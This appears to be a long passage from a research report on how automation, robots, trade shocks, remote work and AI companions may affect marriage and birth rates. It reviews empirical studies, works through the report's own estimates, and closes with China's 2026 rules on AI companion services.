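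Employment rose among both men and women, probably because service jobs expanded, so robots did not cause these changes by reducing employment. But men's average income fell by 5.8 percent, while women's fell by a statistically insignificant 1.6 percent. This fits both Becker's theory and Wilson's, and Anelli and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between the two.

The decline in births within marriage came mainly from women over 30. Births outside marriage rose more among younger women, and mostly among those not living with a partner. A fall in marriage therefore doesn't always lead to fewer births. The estimated effect of robots on total births is zero, but the margin of error is roughly 7 percent in either direction, so robots could have raised or lowered births moderately.

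Anelli and colleagues also report effects on completed fertility. Among women aged 45 and over, an increase of 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers lowered the average number of children by 3.7 percent for married women and raised it by 21 percent for unmarried women. They advise caution, and these figures are probably weak evidence about births because most of these women had their children before the robots arrived. Divorce can also change the averages without changing the number of births. For example, a mother of three who divorces at 44 raises the average for unmarried women.

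The results for births within and outside marriage are more reliable. They held when the researchers let areas with many car or electronics jobs follow different trends, or adjusted for Chinese imports. However, their test for earlier differences in family trends covers only 1980 to 1990, leaving the 15 years before the study period unchecked. The journal version by Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024) reaches the same conclusions.

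### Mixed results in Europe

In Europe, robots had small effects on births, and the direction depended on the region. Researchers measured exposure to robots in a similar way in regions of Germany, France, Italy, the UK, Czechia and Poland, using data mostly from 1997 to 2017. Robots had a clear effect on the overall TFR only in Italy, where each additional robot per 10,000 workers lowered it by about 0.0012. An increase in robots as large as the one in the American table would lower Italy's TFR by about 0.02 children per woman.

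Robots lowered births in German regions with few graduates, and the effect weakened as the share of graduates rose. Italy showed signs of the same pattern, but in France robots were associated with more births in less educated regions.

The effect also varied with local industry. Robots lowered births in the most industrial regions of Germany and the UK, but tended to raise them in industrial parts of Czechia and Poland. Wages are lower in those two countries, so companies have less reason to replace workers with machines. In German regions with many technology and research jobs, births fell among women aged 25 to 29 but rose among older women. Women there may have been postponing children while their careers went well.

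In Germany, France and Italy, births fell more where women held a larger share of factory jobs. This does not fit the American explanation that robots lower births by reducing men's earnings. If that were the reason, births should have fallen most where men held most of the factory jobs, as they did in the UK.

Some of these patterns may be due to chance. The researchers ran 175 regressions, and about nine would be significant at the usual 5 percent level even if robots had no effect. They conclude that robots are not the main reason births fell after the Great Recession.

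### Chinese imports and men's jobs

In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) studied what happened to American families when factories lost business to Chinese competitors. They compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2014, using each area's mix of industries to estimate its exposure to imports, much as the robot studies did. They used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries as an instrumental variable.

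They also separated competition in industries that mostly employed men from competition in those that mostly employed women. The effects below are for a rise of one percentage point in the Chinese share of the market, about the average increase per decade:

| | All industries | Men's jobs | Women's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Share of women aged 18–39 who are married, in percentage points | −1.0 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
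| Share of mothers who are unmarried, in percentage points | +0.5 (not statistically significant) | +3.3 | −2.6 |

Job losses among men lowered births and marriages, while job losses among women raised both, as Becker's theory predicts. If births had depended only on the local economy, they would have fallen in both cases. Among people under 26, men who lost work were often neither employed nor studying, while women mostly went back to school. Import competition also increased deaths from drugs and alcohol among young men.

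The estimate for births may be too large to apply to the whole country. Chinese competition grew by about 2.6 percentage points over the period, which implies a fall of about 3.9 births per 1,000 women, but the actual fall was about 3.5. Other changes may have raised births at the same time. But the estimate comes from comparing local areas, so it misses any benefits of trade that reached all of them, such as cheaper goods.

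### More births but no more marriages in the fracking boom

Economists have used fracking, which extracts oil and gas from shale, to study the opposite change. From the mid-2000s, it brought well-paid work to places that happened to lie above suitable shale. Kearney and Wilson (2017), in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility*, compared 2,044 areas between 1997 and 2012. They left out North Dakota and Montana because the boom had drawn so many workers to that region.

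For each additional $1,000 of predicted oil and gas production per resident, men without a college degree earned 4.4 percent more, and births rose by 6.0 per 1,000 women aged 18 to 34, 3.6 of them to married women and 2.4 to unmarried women. Marriage did not increase. Production in the busiest areas was closer to $500 or $600 per resident, enough to raise births by about 3 percent.

At that level of production, births rose slightly more than men's pay did. That seems like a strong response, but jobs also became easier to find, and landowners received royalties. The result is also less secure for unmarried women, because the rise in their births disappeared when Kearney and Wilson allowed each area its own long-term trend. The same adjustment made the rise for married women much smaller, though Kearney and Wilson argue that it also removes part of the real effect.

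Kearney and Wilson estimate that during the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s, by contrast, a 10 percent rise in earnings increased births within marriage by 7.5 percent, reduced births outside it by 25.5 percent and made women more likely to marry. They suggest that social norms had changed by the time of the fracking boom, so that couples with more money no longer felt they had to marry before having a child. The journal version (Kearney and Wilson, 2018) keeps the main result that births rose during the fracking boom but marriages did not.

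Changing norms can't fully explain why men's losses reduced marriage while their gains didn't increase it, because the import and fracking studies cover many of the same years. Fracking also raised women's earnings, by about half as much as men's, which in Becker's theory would weaken the effect on marriage. Couples may also have seen the boom as temporary. Losing a secure job quickly makes a man a riskier person to marry, but he may need years of steady pay before he seems a safe choice again.

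If AI took jobs from young men for a while, marriage rates might stay lower even after those jobs came back. Births could recover sooner, since they rose during the fracking boom without any increase in marriage.

### How AI differs from robots

Industrial robots mostly replaced physical work in factories, while AI does more office work, so it could affect different families. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) cites an International Monetary Fund report which found that women and better-educated workers are more likely to have jobs highly exposed to AI. Many of these workers could also benefit, because AI can help them do their jobs. But workers who become more productive may also work longer hours, which could lead them to put off having children.

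The import study allows a rough estimate of how much the balance between men and women might matter. If men bear a share *m* of the job losses, the change in births per 1,000 women is

−4.7*m* + 2.0(1 − *m*)

Men bore about 60 percent of the losses from Chinese imports, which implies a fall in births of 2.0, not far from the direct estimate of 1.5. If men and women bore equal shares, the fall would be about 1.3. Births would stop falling only if women bore 70 percent of the losses.

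But office workers may respond differently from factory workers. Women's job losses in factories could raise births only if their partners earned enough to support a family. Graduates often marry other graduates, so if AI removes junior jobs in law and finance, both partners may lose income. Giammarco Alderotti and colleagues reviewed European research in 2021 and found that temporary contracts reduce births more when women hold them than when men do. In countries where couples depend on two incomes, women's job losses may therefore lower births.

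### What AI has done to young people's jobs so far

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which produced these figures, warns that they do not show how much of the difference AI caused. It finds that AI exposure has so far been linked more to changes in employment than to changes in basic pay. Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* reports that the gaps shrink after adjusting for education and that some of the trends began before generative AI became widespread.

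Other evidence suggests the effect on the wider economy is still small. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) linked AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers and found just a slight effect on overall unemployment. Other researchers found no clear effect of AI exposure on layoffs or job vacancies. The vacancy finding is hard to reconcile with a large drop in entry-level hiring.

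A hiring slowdown would affect families mainly by delaying stable work. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese news outlet, cites a Harvard study in which companies that adopted generative AI hired 7.7 percent fewer junior staff over 18 months. Junior staff already at these companies became more likely to be promoted. Young people could therefore take longer to get their first job but advance faster once they had one, so it is unclear whether they would have children later overall.

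Any effect on births will also take time to appear. A graduate who couldn't find a job at 23 in 2025 would probably not have had a child until around 2030 anyway. Adserà describes how AI might affect births through work, but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Researchers could measure it by following individuals. *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, by Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, does this for robots. It links population registers to the number of robots in each industry to study marriages, births and divorces. A similar study of AI could check whether people in occupations exposed to AI have fewer children, which comparisons between regions can't show directly.

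### Will AI push births down?

Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, thinks AI will probably lower them. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, he quotes the sociologist Alice Evans, who describes a possible future in which AI cuts graduates' wages and AI companions compete with real relationships. These effects could reinforce each other, because a young man without a job has less money for dates and more time at home.

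Hess relies heavily on the history of contraception, television and smartphones. These are weak evidence of how losing work affects births, because they changed births mainly in other ways. Robots are a closer precedent for that part of his argument. In the United States, they changed which women had children but did not clearly change how many children were born.

That may not happen again, however. Births outside marriage made up for the decline in births within marriage, and the increase was larger among women under 30. Adserà notes that teenage births also rose in some disadvantaged groups during earlier downturns, but says such increases are less likely now that teenage births have fallen so far. If AI reduces births within marriage in the same way, total births could fall.

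Fear of AI could also lower births before many jobs disappear. The Washington Examiner's *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026), an opinion article, argues that economic unpredictability is already keeping people from starting families. In surveys, people who use AI more at work are more afraid that it will replace them, even within similar occupations. Fear could therefore spread as AI use grows, whether or not layoffs increase. But this fear might not affect births much. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* simulates how robots affect the age when people have their first child, and finds that uncertainty makes very little difference, while changes in cost matter far more.

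AI could also make young workers more productive and better paid, and the fracking study suggests that births would then rise. Births are most likely to fall if AI removes well-paid entry-level jobs for men and nothing comparable replaces them. Even then, the effect on births would be limited as long as the job losses were confined to workers in their early twenties, because women aged 30 and over account for slightly more than half of the US total fertility rate. AI has so far had little visible effect on employment at those ages.

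## How automation could raise births through time, care and money

Losing a job to automation takes away income but frees time, and raising children requires both. If something else replaced the lost pay, automation could raise births, because parents would give up less to look after a child. Machines could also take over some housework and care, and AI could help people who have trouble conceiving. The evidence for these effects is uneven, since remote work seems to help some couples have another child, while extra money mostly leads people to have children earlier.

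### What a child costs in money and time

In the standard economic model of fertility, which goes back to a 1960 paper by Gary Becker, a child costs the goods that parents buy plus the time they spend on care, valued at the wage they could have earned. If *g* is the cost of goods, *t* the years of paid work that parents give up and *w* the yearly wage, the price of a child is

*g* + *tw*

Suppose a couple could earn $4 million by working a combined 80 years at $50,000 a year. Each child requires $200,000 in goods and four years away from paid work, so the full cost per child is $200,000 + 4 × $50,000 = $400,000. In a simple version of the model, the couple devote a fixed fifth of their $4 million to children, which is enough for two.

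Automation then halves their wage. With two children they would earn $1.8 million over their lives instead of $3.6 million, and the government pays them the missing $1.8 million, so their income is unchanged. But four years at home now cost them $100,000 in lost wages, so the price of a child falls to $300,000. If they worked all 80 years, they would have $3.8 million (80 years at $25,000, plus the transfer), and a fifth of that pays for 2.5 children.

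| | Yearly wage | Lifetime transfer | Price of a child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $50,000 | none | $400,000 | 2.0 |
| Wage halved, no transfer | $25,000 | none | $300,000 | 1.3 |
| Wage halved, income replaced | $25,000 | $1.8 million | $300,000 | 2.5 |
| No paid work, income replaced | $0 | $3.6 million | $200,000 | 3.6 |

The last row is hard to believe because it assigns no value to the time of people without jobs, who would still value sleep, travel and video games. A lower wage also reduces the earnings people give up to do these things, which compete with children for their time.

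The prediction of 2.5 children could also fail for other reasons. Parents might use their free time and secure income to compete over schools, tutors and housing. If that added $100,000 to the cost of each child, the price would return to $400,000 and the couple would have 1.9 children. Parents might also doubt that the transfer will last the twenty years it takes to raise a child. A couple who planned as if it would stop would have 1.3 children. The model also assumes that people are already in couples, so it doesn't account for those who can't find a partner.

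No country has yet experienced a general fall in wages offset by transfers, so researchers can only test the parts of the model separately.

### Washing machines and the baby boom

The US total fertility rate rose from a little over 2 in the mid-1930s to more than 3.6 in 1957. In 2005 the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Guillaume Vandenbroucke proposed that household machines were largely responsible. For more than a century, rising wages had made parents' time more expensive, and births had fallen. Then washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners sharply cut the work of running a home with children. In the model above, the fall in *t* outweighed the rise in *w* for a while.

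If household appliances caused the baby boom, births should have risen most where families acquired them. But *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?* (Bailey and Collins, 2009) found that US counties with more appliances and electricity had lower fertility between 1940 and 1960. This could be because richer, more urban places had both more appliances and smaller families. The 2011 journal version also found that fertility rose less where appliance ownership and electrification grew more, which is harder to explain by such differences between counties. Women who had electricity as young adults also ended up with fewer children, so the pattern doesn't just reflect a change in when women gave birth.

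The Amish are the hardest case for the appliance theory to explain. They strictly limited their use of modern household technology, yet they had a sizable baby boom at the same time as everyone else. Appliances might still have raised births a little in other families, but something else must have caused much of the boom.

Saving time at home doesn't have to lead to more children, even in Becker's framework. Bailey and Collins suggest that families also value other things they produce at home, which can take the place of more children. A mother with a washing machine might use the time saved to cook better meals or give more attention to the two children she has.

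A woman might also use the time a machine saves her to take a job. In *Liberation Technology?*, Ager and Coluccia (2026) studied the sewing machine in nineteenth-century Massachusetts, where it was used in both factories and homes. Women from poorer households worked more for pay, married later and had fewer children. The machine saved wealthier women work at home, and they started families earlier. A household robot could also affect births differently across families if some people used the time it saved to earn more.

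### Money without work

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2024 it was $1,702 a person, or $6,808 for a family of four. Parents receive it for their children too, so it offsets part of the cost of raising each child as well as adding to the family's income.

Estimates suggest that births rose by about 13 percent in the first years of Alaska's dividend. Luo and Zhou (2026) set out to break down this increase in *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*. Using surveys from 1976 to 2025, they compared Alaskan women with women in other states, separately for each generation and age group. They then split the difference into a part that varied with age, which shows births moving earlier or later, and a part that varied between generations, which shows a change in the total number of births.

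Much of the early rise in births came from women having children sooner. The effect was largest among women in their early twenties and below average among women in their mid-thirties. Luo and Zhou estimate that the dividend raised lifetime births by about 0.1 per woman in the first generations to receive it, and they project almost no gain for women now entering their childbearing years.

The projection is less certain. Luo and Zhou use the years from 1976 to 1981 as their baseline, so any later change in Alaska relative to other states can look like an effect of the dividend. Alaska's economy depends heavily on oil, and workers had moved there in the 1970s to build a pipeline. A second method, which gave more weight to states that resembled Alaska before 1982, produced much the same age pattern.

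Lotteries provide a cleaner test because chance decides who gets the money. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families?*, followed Swedish players who were 18 to 44 when they won, comparing people who had the same odds but received different prizes. These are the effects of winning a million kronor, or about $140,000, which is more than five years of disposable income for a typical Swede:

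| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Married within five years, if unmarried | +4.7 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Divorced within two years, if married | No clear effect | +3.7 percentage points |
| Children born within ten years | +0.056 | Small increase, not statistically significant |

For men, that is 14 percent more children than they would otherwise have had in those ten years. For men and women together, the gain was 0.033 children. The difference between the sexes could be due to chance. It appeared mainly among winners over 35, an age when women have less time left to conceive.

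Cesarini and colleagues calculate that changes in marriage and divorce account for roughly 20 to 40 percent of the additional children among men. The gain in marriages was concentrated among men with below-median incomes. These men may have married because the prize made them more attractive than other men, or because they could finally afford a home. The Swedish data can't separate these explanations. Giving everybody the same amount would cancel any advantage over other men, but it could still help them all afford homes. Cesarini and colleagues point out that if men had more children because of that advantage, a general rise in wealth would probably have a smaller effect than the one they estimate.

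Winning the lottery had an even weaker effect on family size in the United States. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2025) used tax records on more than 888,000 people who won state lotteries between the ages of 25 and 44. Births rose slightly in the year after a win, mostly among people who had no children yet, but the difference was gone after five years. Bulman and colleagues can rule out a gain of even 0.01 children per $100,000 over that period. Winning increased marriage about equally among single women and single men, unlike in Sweden, and about half of the overall increase remained after five years.

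Cesarini and colleagues combine the Swedish and American results with a study of lottery winners in Taiwan and estimate an average of 0.0095 additional children per $100,000 won within five years, or one child for about every 105 people who win that amount. In the worked example, another $100,000 would raise the couple's number of children from 2 to 2.05, an increase about five times as large. The five-year window misses later births, but the model probably still exaggerates how much people spend on having more children when they get richer.

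A lottery prize leaves the winner's wage unchanged, however, so these studies do not test whether births rise when parents give up less pay to spend time at home. Some indirect evidence suggests they do. Cesarini and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of other changes in income or wealth, many of which used job losses. Higher income generally went with more births for men, but in many of the studies it went with fewer for women. Lottery money did not lower women's births. The contrast makes sense if a raise increases the pay a mother gives up by spending time at home and a prize doesn't. That explanation also fits the finding that births rose where Chinese imports took women's factory jobs.

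A state income paid after widespread automation would therefore probably do little by itself to raise births. It could have more effect among couples who no longer had to give up as much pay to spend time raising children, provided they trusted the payments to continue.

### Working from home

Remote work lets parents keep more of their pay while at home, which may explain why German mothers with broadband had more children. The pandemic was a much larger test of how remote work affects births.

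Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *Work from Home and Fertility*, approached the question in three ways:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Both partners work from home at least one day a week, compared with neither, in 38 countries | 0.32 more children per woman over a lifetime |
| The same comparison in the United States | 0.47 more children per woman over a lifetime |
| US women aged 20 to 39 asked to imagine gaining the option for good | 0.15 more planned children |
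| The same women asked to imagine losing it | 0.10 fewer planned children |
| US women aged 25 to 40 whose occupation, in their state, had 10 percentage points more job adverts offering remote work | 4.5% higher yearly birth rate |

The comparisons between couples are the least reliable evidence of an effect, because parents may look for remote jobs after they have children. Their lifetime totals also include children people plan to have but haven't yet had. The difference in actual recent births is much smaller. Reason's *Research Suggests People Who Work From Home Are Having More Babies* reports from a 2025 version of the study that women who worked from home had 0.039 more children since 2021 than similar women who did not. That comparison considers only the woman's working arrangements, not her partner's.

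The job adverts are better evidence, since few women could have chosen an occupation expecting a pandemic to make it remote. Davis and colleagues measured how much remote work grew in each occupation and state between 2017–2019 and 2023–2024. If the link with births is causal, the lasting growth in remote work led to 68,000 additional US births in 2024, nearly 2 percent of the total. But the occupations that became remote mostly employ graduates, who may also have fared better after the pandemic in other ways. Two years of births also can't show whether women will have more children over their lifetimes.

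In a March 2026 draft, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues estimate a much larger figure of 291,000 births. This figure covers all remote work, including what existed before the pandemic, and relies on the survey comparisons. They also estimate that if remote work became as common in Japan and South Korea as it is on average in Canada, Britain and the United States, their fertility rates would rise by 4 to 5 percent. South Korea's would rise from 0.80 to about 0.84 children per woman.

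The gains seem to come mostly from couples who already have a child. Aksoy and colleagues cite research by Lu and others, which found that the shift to remote work raised births mainly by adding second and later children, especially among college-educated women aged 25 to 34. Remote work may also help some unmarried people marry. Stone and Ozimek found that remote workers were more likely to plan to marry within a year, and suggest that remote work makes it easier to move closer to a partner. But people who work at home lose the office as a place to meet a partner.

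AI could make remote work more or less common. Adserà expects it to spread with software that schedules and monitors staff, though the same software could leave parents on call around the clock. AI could also take over the office jobs that people now do from home. A mother who lost such a job would have more time for children but would lose the arrangement that let her combine raising them with earning a salary.

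### Robots, childcare and fertility treatment

AI help with housework, childcare or conception would mainly benefit people who already have a partner and want a child. In 2026, the help available at home is modest. Robot vacuums clean floors, and chatbots can plan meals, explain a baby's rash or help with homework, but a parent still has to be there to keep a young child safe. Care robots such as Japan's Paro are meant for old people, and Adserà considers it an open question how far parents would accept similar machines for their children.

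Adserà describes a 2023 survey in which Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain about 17 household tasks. On average, the researchers predicted that within ten years machines could take over 44 percent of the time people spend on housework, but only 28 percent of the time they spend on care. These are estimates of what will be technically possible, and families may not be able to afford the machines or want them.

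If machines took over 28 percent of the four working years that the couple in the example gives up for each child, at their original wage of $50,000, the price of a child would fall from $400,000 to $344,000. The model would then predict 2.3 children instead of 2. The history of household appliances is a reason to expect a smaller increase. Parents may spend the time on their existing children or on their jobs, and if a machine only cleans and cooks, somebody still has to stay at home. A robot that could safely look after a small child for a working day would be a much bigger change than anything in the appliance studies, because it could replace the care that keeps parents out of paid work.

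Fertility treatment already uses AI. Apps such as Natural Cycles and Clue predict when a woman will ovulate, and clinics use AI to adjust hormone doses, assess eggs and sperm, and choose embryos for in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In June 2025, doctors at Columbia University announced the first pregnancy from STAR, a system that finds sperm in samples where people can see none. STAR was still in its clinical phase in early 2026, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Why innovations in fertility care could further delay childbearing* (2026). Such a system could let couples have a biological child when they would otherwise have none.

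The effect on national birth rates is likely to be small. In a country where 3 percent of babies come from IVF, raising the success rate by a fifth would increase births by at most 0.6 percent. The increase would be smaller if many couples who benefited would have succeeded on a later attempt anyway. It could be larger if better results or lower prices brought in many new patients. But Adserà notes that treatment is expensive, public funding varies and the benefits so far go mainly to wealthier and better-educated people.

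Better fertility treatment could lower births if it persuaded people to wait too long. Suppose that 20 out of 100 women who want a child need treatment, and that it works for half of them. Ten remain childless. If AI raises the success rate to 60 percent, eight remain childless. But if the better odds also encourage more women to wait, and 30 need treatment as a result, 12 remain childless. Nobody has shown that AI is having this effect, and the risk depends on whether patients get realistic estimates of their chances of having a child at 40.

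## How large an AI effect could be and whether data would show it

If one young adult in twenty had a lasting romance with an AI companion, births in a typical rich country might fall by about 1 percent, or roughly 36,000 a year in the United States. Researchers could not detect so small an effect in national birth figures, and better working arrangements for parents could cancel it out.

No study has measured how AI companions affect births. The estimates below are this report's own and rest partly on guesses, so they are most useful for showing which guesses matter.

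### Counting the couples who never form

Take a country with a total fertility rate (TFR) of 1.6, about the US level. Suppose that 5 percent of young adults have a lasting romance with an AI companion. Of those who would otherwise have found a partner, 30 percent stay single for years. Some of them pair up later and have children after all, so only half of the missing births never happen. The fall in births is then

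5% × 30% × 50% = 0.75%

That lowers the TFR by 0.012 children per woman. In the United States it would mean about 27,000 fewer births a year.

Only the 5 percent has any data behind it. It lies between the survey in which under 1 percent of unpartnered young Americans had an AI partner and the one in which 10 percent had recently used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend. The other two numbers are guesses, and the result changes a lot with them:

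| Young adults in an AI romance | Partnerships lost | Births never made up | Fall in births | Change in a TFR of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 30% | 0.03% | −0.0005 |
| 5% | 30% | 50% | 0.75% | −0.012 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 3% | −0.048 |
| 20% | 50% | 70% | 7% | −0.112 |
| 100% | 30% | 50% | 15% | −0.240 |

The last row, in which every young adult has an AI partner, is unrealistic, but even there births fall by only 15 percent. The US TFR fell by 26 percent between 2007 and 2025, from about 2.12 to 1.57. If half of the missing births were still made up later, companions would have to keep about 52 percent of people single for years to match that decline, rather than the 30 percent assumed in the table.

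A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) cites a survey in which 28 percent of Americans had an intimate or romantic relationship with AI. Using that figure would raise the estimate from 0.75 to 4.2 percent. But the survey came from a counselling firm, and most other surveys found far fewer such relationships.

The calculation also leaves out the people users might have partnered with. If 5 percent of both men and women used companions, 1.5 percent of each sex would stop looking for a partner. If they would have paired at random, and the people they would have paired with find nobody else, nearly 3 percent of couples never form and births fall by 1.5 percent. If the men and women left behind pair up with each other, the fall returns to 0.75 percent. Such pairing is harder if most users are of one sex, because most of the people left behind are then of the other sex.

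If lonely people choose AI companions, many of them would have stayed single or had few children anyway. If users would otherwise have had half as many children as average, the fall shrinks to about 0.4 percent.

### Borrowing the iPhone's effect

Another estimate uses the plausibility check that Myers and Hooper applied to the iPhone. It multiplies the share of couples exposed to a technology by the fraction of births each exposed couple loses. If 5 percent of men and 5 percent of women use AI companions and people pair at random, neither partner is a user in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of couples. The other 9.75 percent are exposed through at least one partner. If 20 percent of each sex use companions, 36 percent of couples are exposed.

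The iPhone estimates imply that exposed couples had 14 to 37 percent fewer births when the woman was 20 to 24, and 5 to 14 percent fewer when she was 25 to 39. Women under 25 account for only a fifth of the US TFR. Weighting the estimates by each age group's share of the TFR, and applying the 25–39 range to women 40 and older, gives an average reduction of 8 to 19 percent.

| | 5% of each sex use companions | 20% of each sex use companions |
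|---|---|---|
| Couples exposed | 9.75% | 36% |
| Fall in births, using the iPhone effect at ages 20–24 | 1.4–3.6% | 5–13% |
| Fall in births, weighting the iPhone effect by age | 0.8–1.9% | 2.8–7.0% |

Even the lower row may be far too high. The iPhone effect is disputed, and if the recession or city life explains most of it, these estimates should be much smaller too. The iPhone also reached people who had never owned a modern smartphone, whereas AI companions reach people who already spend hours on one. If three quarters of the time spent with a companion replaces scrolling and other solitary entertainment, and the effect shrinks in proportion, the range of 1.4 to 3.6 percent falls to 0.3 to 0.9 percent.

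But an AI companion can imitate a partner in ways that an early iPhone could not. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a student who talked to a chatbot character for more than five hours a day. A few users like her could affect the number of couples more than many more users who chat for ten minutes a day.

At 5 percent use, a reasonable middle guess is that the birth rate would fall by around 1 percent. The two methods give similar results, but this is weak confirmation because one relies on guesses and the other on a disputed study.

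### What could cancel the fall

AI could also help people have children they already want. The growth of remote work may have added 68,000 US births in 2024, about two and a half times the 27,000 that AI companions would prevent in the central estimate. If AI made remote work more common, the added births could easily outweigh those lost to a small drop in the number of couples.

Suppose that remote work causes half of the 0.32-child gap between couples where both partners work from home and couples where neither does. Then 7.5 percent of couples would need to switch from neither partner working from home to both to offset a loss of 0.012 children per woman.

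Caixin Global's *The AI economy is accelerating the global baby bust* (2026) argues that AI will lower births overall, partly because parents will spend more on education to prepare children for a harder job market. But it suggests using AI's efficiency gains to give parents flexible hours, remote work and shorter weeks. That depends on employers, who could instead keep the same hours and ask for more output. If AI removed home-based or entry-level jobs, it could lower births further.

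Gains and losses in births would probably affect different people. For example, 100 women might be expected to have 160 children between them. If one woman who would have had two children never finds a partner and has none, and two mothers who work from home each have one more child, the total is still 160. The total fertility rate would not change, although one more woman would be childless. Researchers therefore need to look at first births and childlessness separately from the total.

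### How many births a study would need

Even when nothing changes, the number of births in a region varies by chance. The typical variation is about the square root of the number of births, so for 100,000 births it is 316, or 0.32 percent. The difference between two such groups varies by about 0.45 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need the effect to be 2.8 times as large as this variation. With *N* births in each group, the smallest effect they can reliably detect is

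2.8 × √(2/*N*)

| Births in each group | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.25% |
| 157,000 | 1.0% |
| 280,000 | 0.75% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

These sample sizes, which look manageable for a large country, apply only if one group uses companions and the other doesn't. In practice, researchers might compare regions where 6 percent of young adults have an AI romance with regions where 4 percent do. On the central estimate, births would differ by only 0.3 percent, and each group would need about 1.7 million births, nearly half of all US births in a year.

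Local trends are a bigger problem than chance. Birth rates in two regions can drift apart because of housing costs, migration or a factory closure. When Myers and Hooper tested a false launch date, they found a fall of 3.9 percent among women aged 20 to 24, several times the effect that companions might have.

If local trends typically make birth rates in two regions diverge by 1 percent, comparing the two can't reliably detect an effect smaller than 2.8 percent, however many births each region has. Comparing many pairs of regions helps if their trends are unrelated. With 20 pairs and 100,000 births in each region, the smallest reliably detectable effect falls to about 0.7 percent. But the places where companions spread fastest may all be young, urban and well educated, and so share the same trends. The iPhone study also had this problem.

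### Why national birth rates won't settle it

The US general fertility rate fell by 22 percent between 2007 and 2024, or about 1.5 percent a year. An AI effect of 1 percent would equal eight months of that decline. If it built up over five years, it would change the rate by 0.2 percent a year, much less than the later correction to the 2024 figure.

Births are falling faster in China. The yearly number has roughly halved since 2016, a drop of about 7 percent a year, so a 1 percent effect would equal less than two months of that decline.

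Researchers would also need to know how many births there would have been without AI. A national series has no comparison group, so any answer depends on how they extend the earlier trend. Continuing the old trend would hide an AI effect if births had been about to level off, and would lead researchers to wrongly attribute a drop to AI if the decline had been about to speed up for other reasons.

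Some predictions about AI's effect on birth rates are almost impossible to test. In an article for the Institute for Family Studies, Daniel Hess quotes the sociologist Brad Wilcox, who warns that AI could push marriage and fertility "to new lows". The US fertility rate is already at a record low, so a fall of 0.01 children per woman would be a new low, whether or not AI caused it.

Even a clear change in yearly births could be temporary. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, point out that policies meant to raise births can change the yearly figures a lot with little effect on how many children women have over their lives. The same could happen if AI companions delayed relationships by two or three years.

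### China's rules on AI companions

China has made the largest sudden change in access to AI companions so far. Its internet regulator and four other agencies issued rules on 10 April 2026 for AI services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July.

China's rules for AI companion services forbid companies from making users emotionally dependent or damaging their real relationships, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Services must not aim to replace real social contact and must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Companies may not offer virtual partners to minors, but the rules contain no such ban for adults.

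The largest companies went further than the rules required. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) reported that Doubao and Qwen announced on 4 July that user-created characters would stop working on 15 July. Tencent's Yuanbao had already removed its own on 30 June. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that the rules leave companies to judge what counts as sustained emotional interaction, and that all three removed the characters and kept the general assistant.

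Many Chinese people suspect the government wants women to have children instead of AI boyfriends. Fu (2026), in *‘I still miss him’*, quotes a 22-year-old designer who believes any app that keeps women from giving birth "gets banned". In The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It’s a problem for Beijing*, the researcher Hong Shen suggests that official concern about low birth rates may be contributing to a wider rethink of AI.

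The published evidence gives this theory only limited support. In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 1 lists the aims as the healthy development of these services, national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights, and doesn't mention births. Experts quoted by Fu point instead to mental health and to suicides in the United States. The strictest ban also protects minors, and the government isn't urging minors to have children. If raising births had been the main aim, a ban on virtual partners for adults would have made more sense. Still, the rule against replacing real relationships covers adults too, and officials may have had more than one reason for it.

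### Could China's shutdown show an effect on births?

Researchers could compare Chinese cities where many people had AI partners on Doubao or Qwen with cities where few did, before and after July 2026. If AI companions displace human partners, more people in the first group should start dating, then marry and have children.

The comparison would be weak because users could switch to other apps. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app, and smaller apps kept running. Some users paid to rebuild their AI partners elsewhere, though several told Sixth Tone that the copies never felt the same.

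Use may also have been changing before the rules. The Star reported that monthly downloads of Maoxiang and Xingye, another popular companion app, had already fallen by about 95 percent from their peak. Downloads count only new installations, so existing users may have kept using the apps, and Shen thinks some people had switched to general chatbots. Simply comparing the months before and after July would mix the effect of the shutdown with that of any earlier change.

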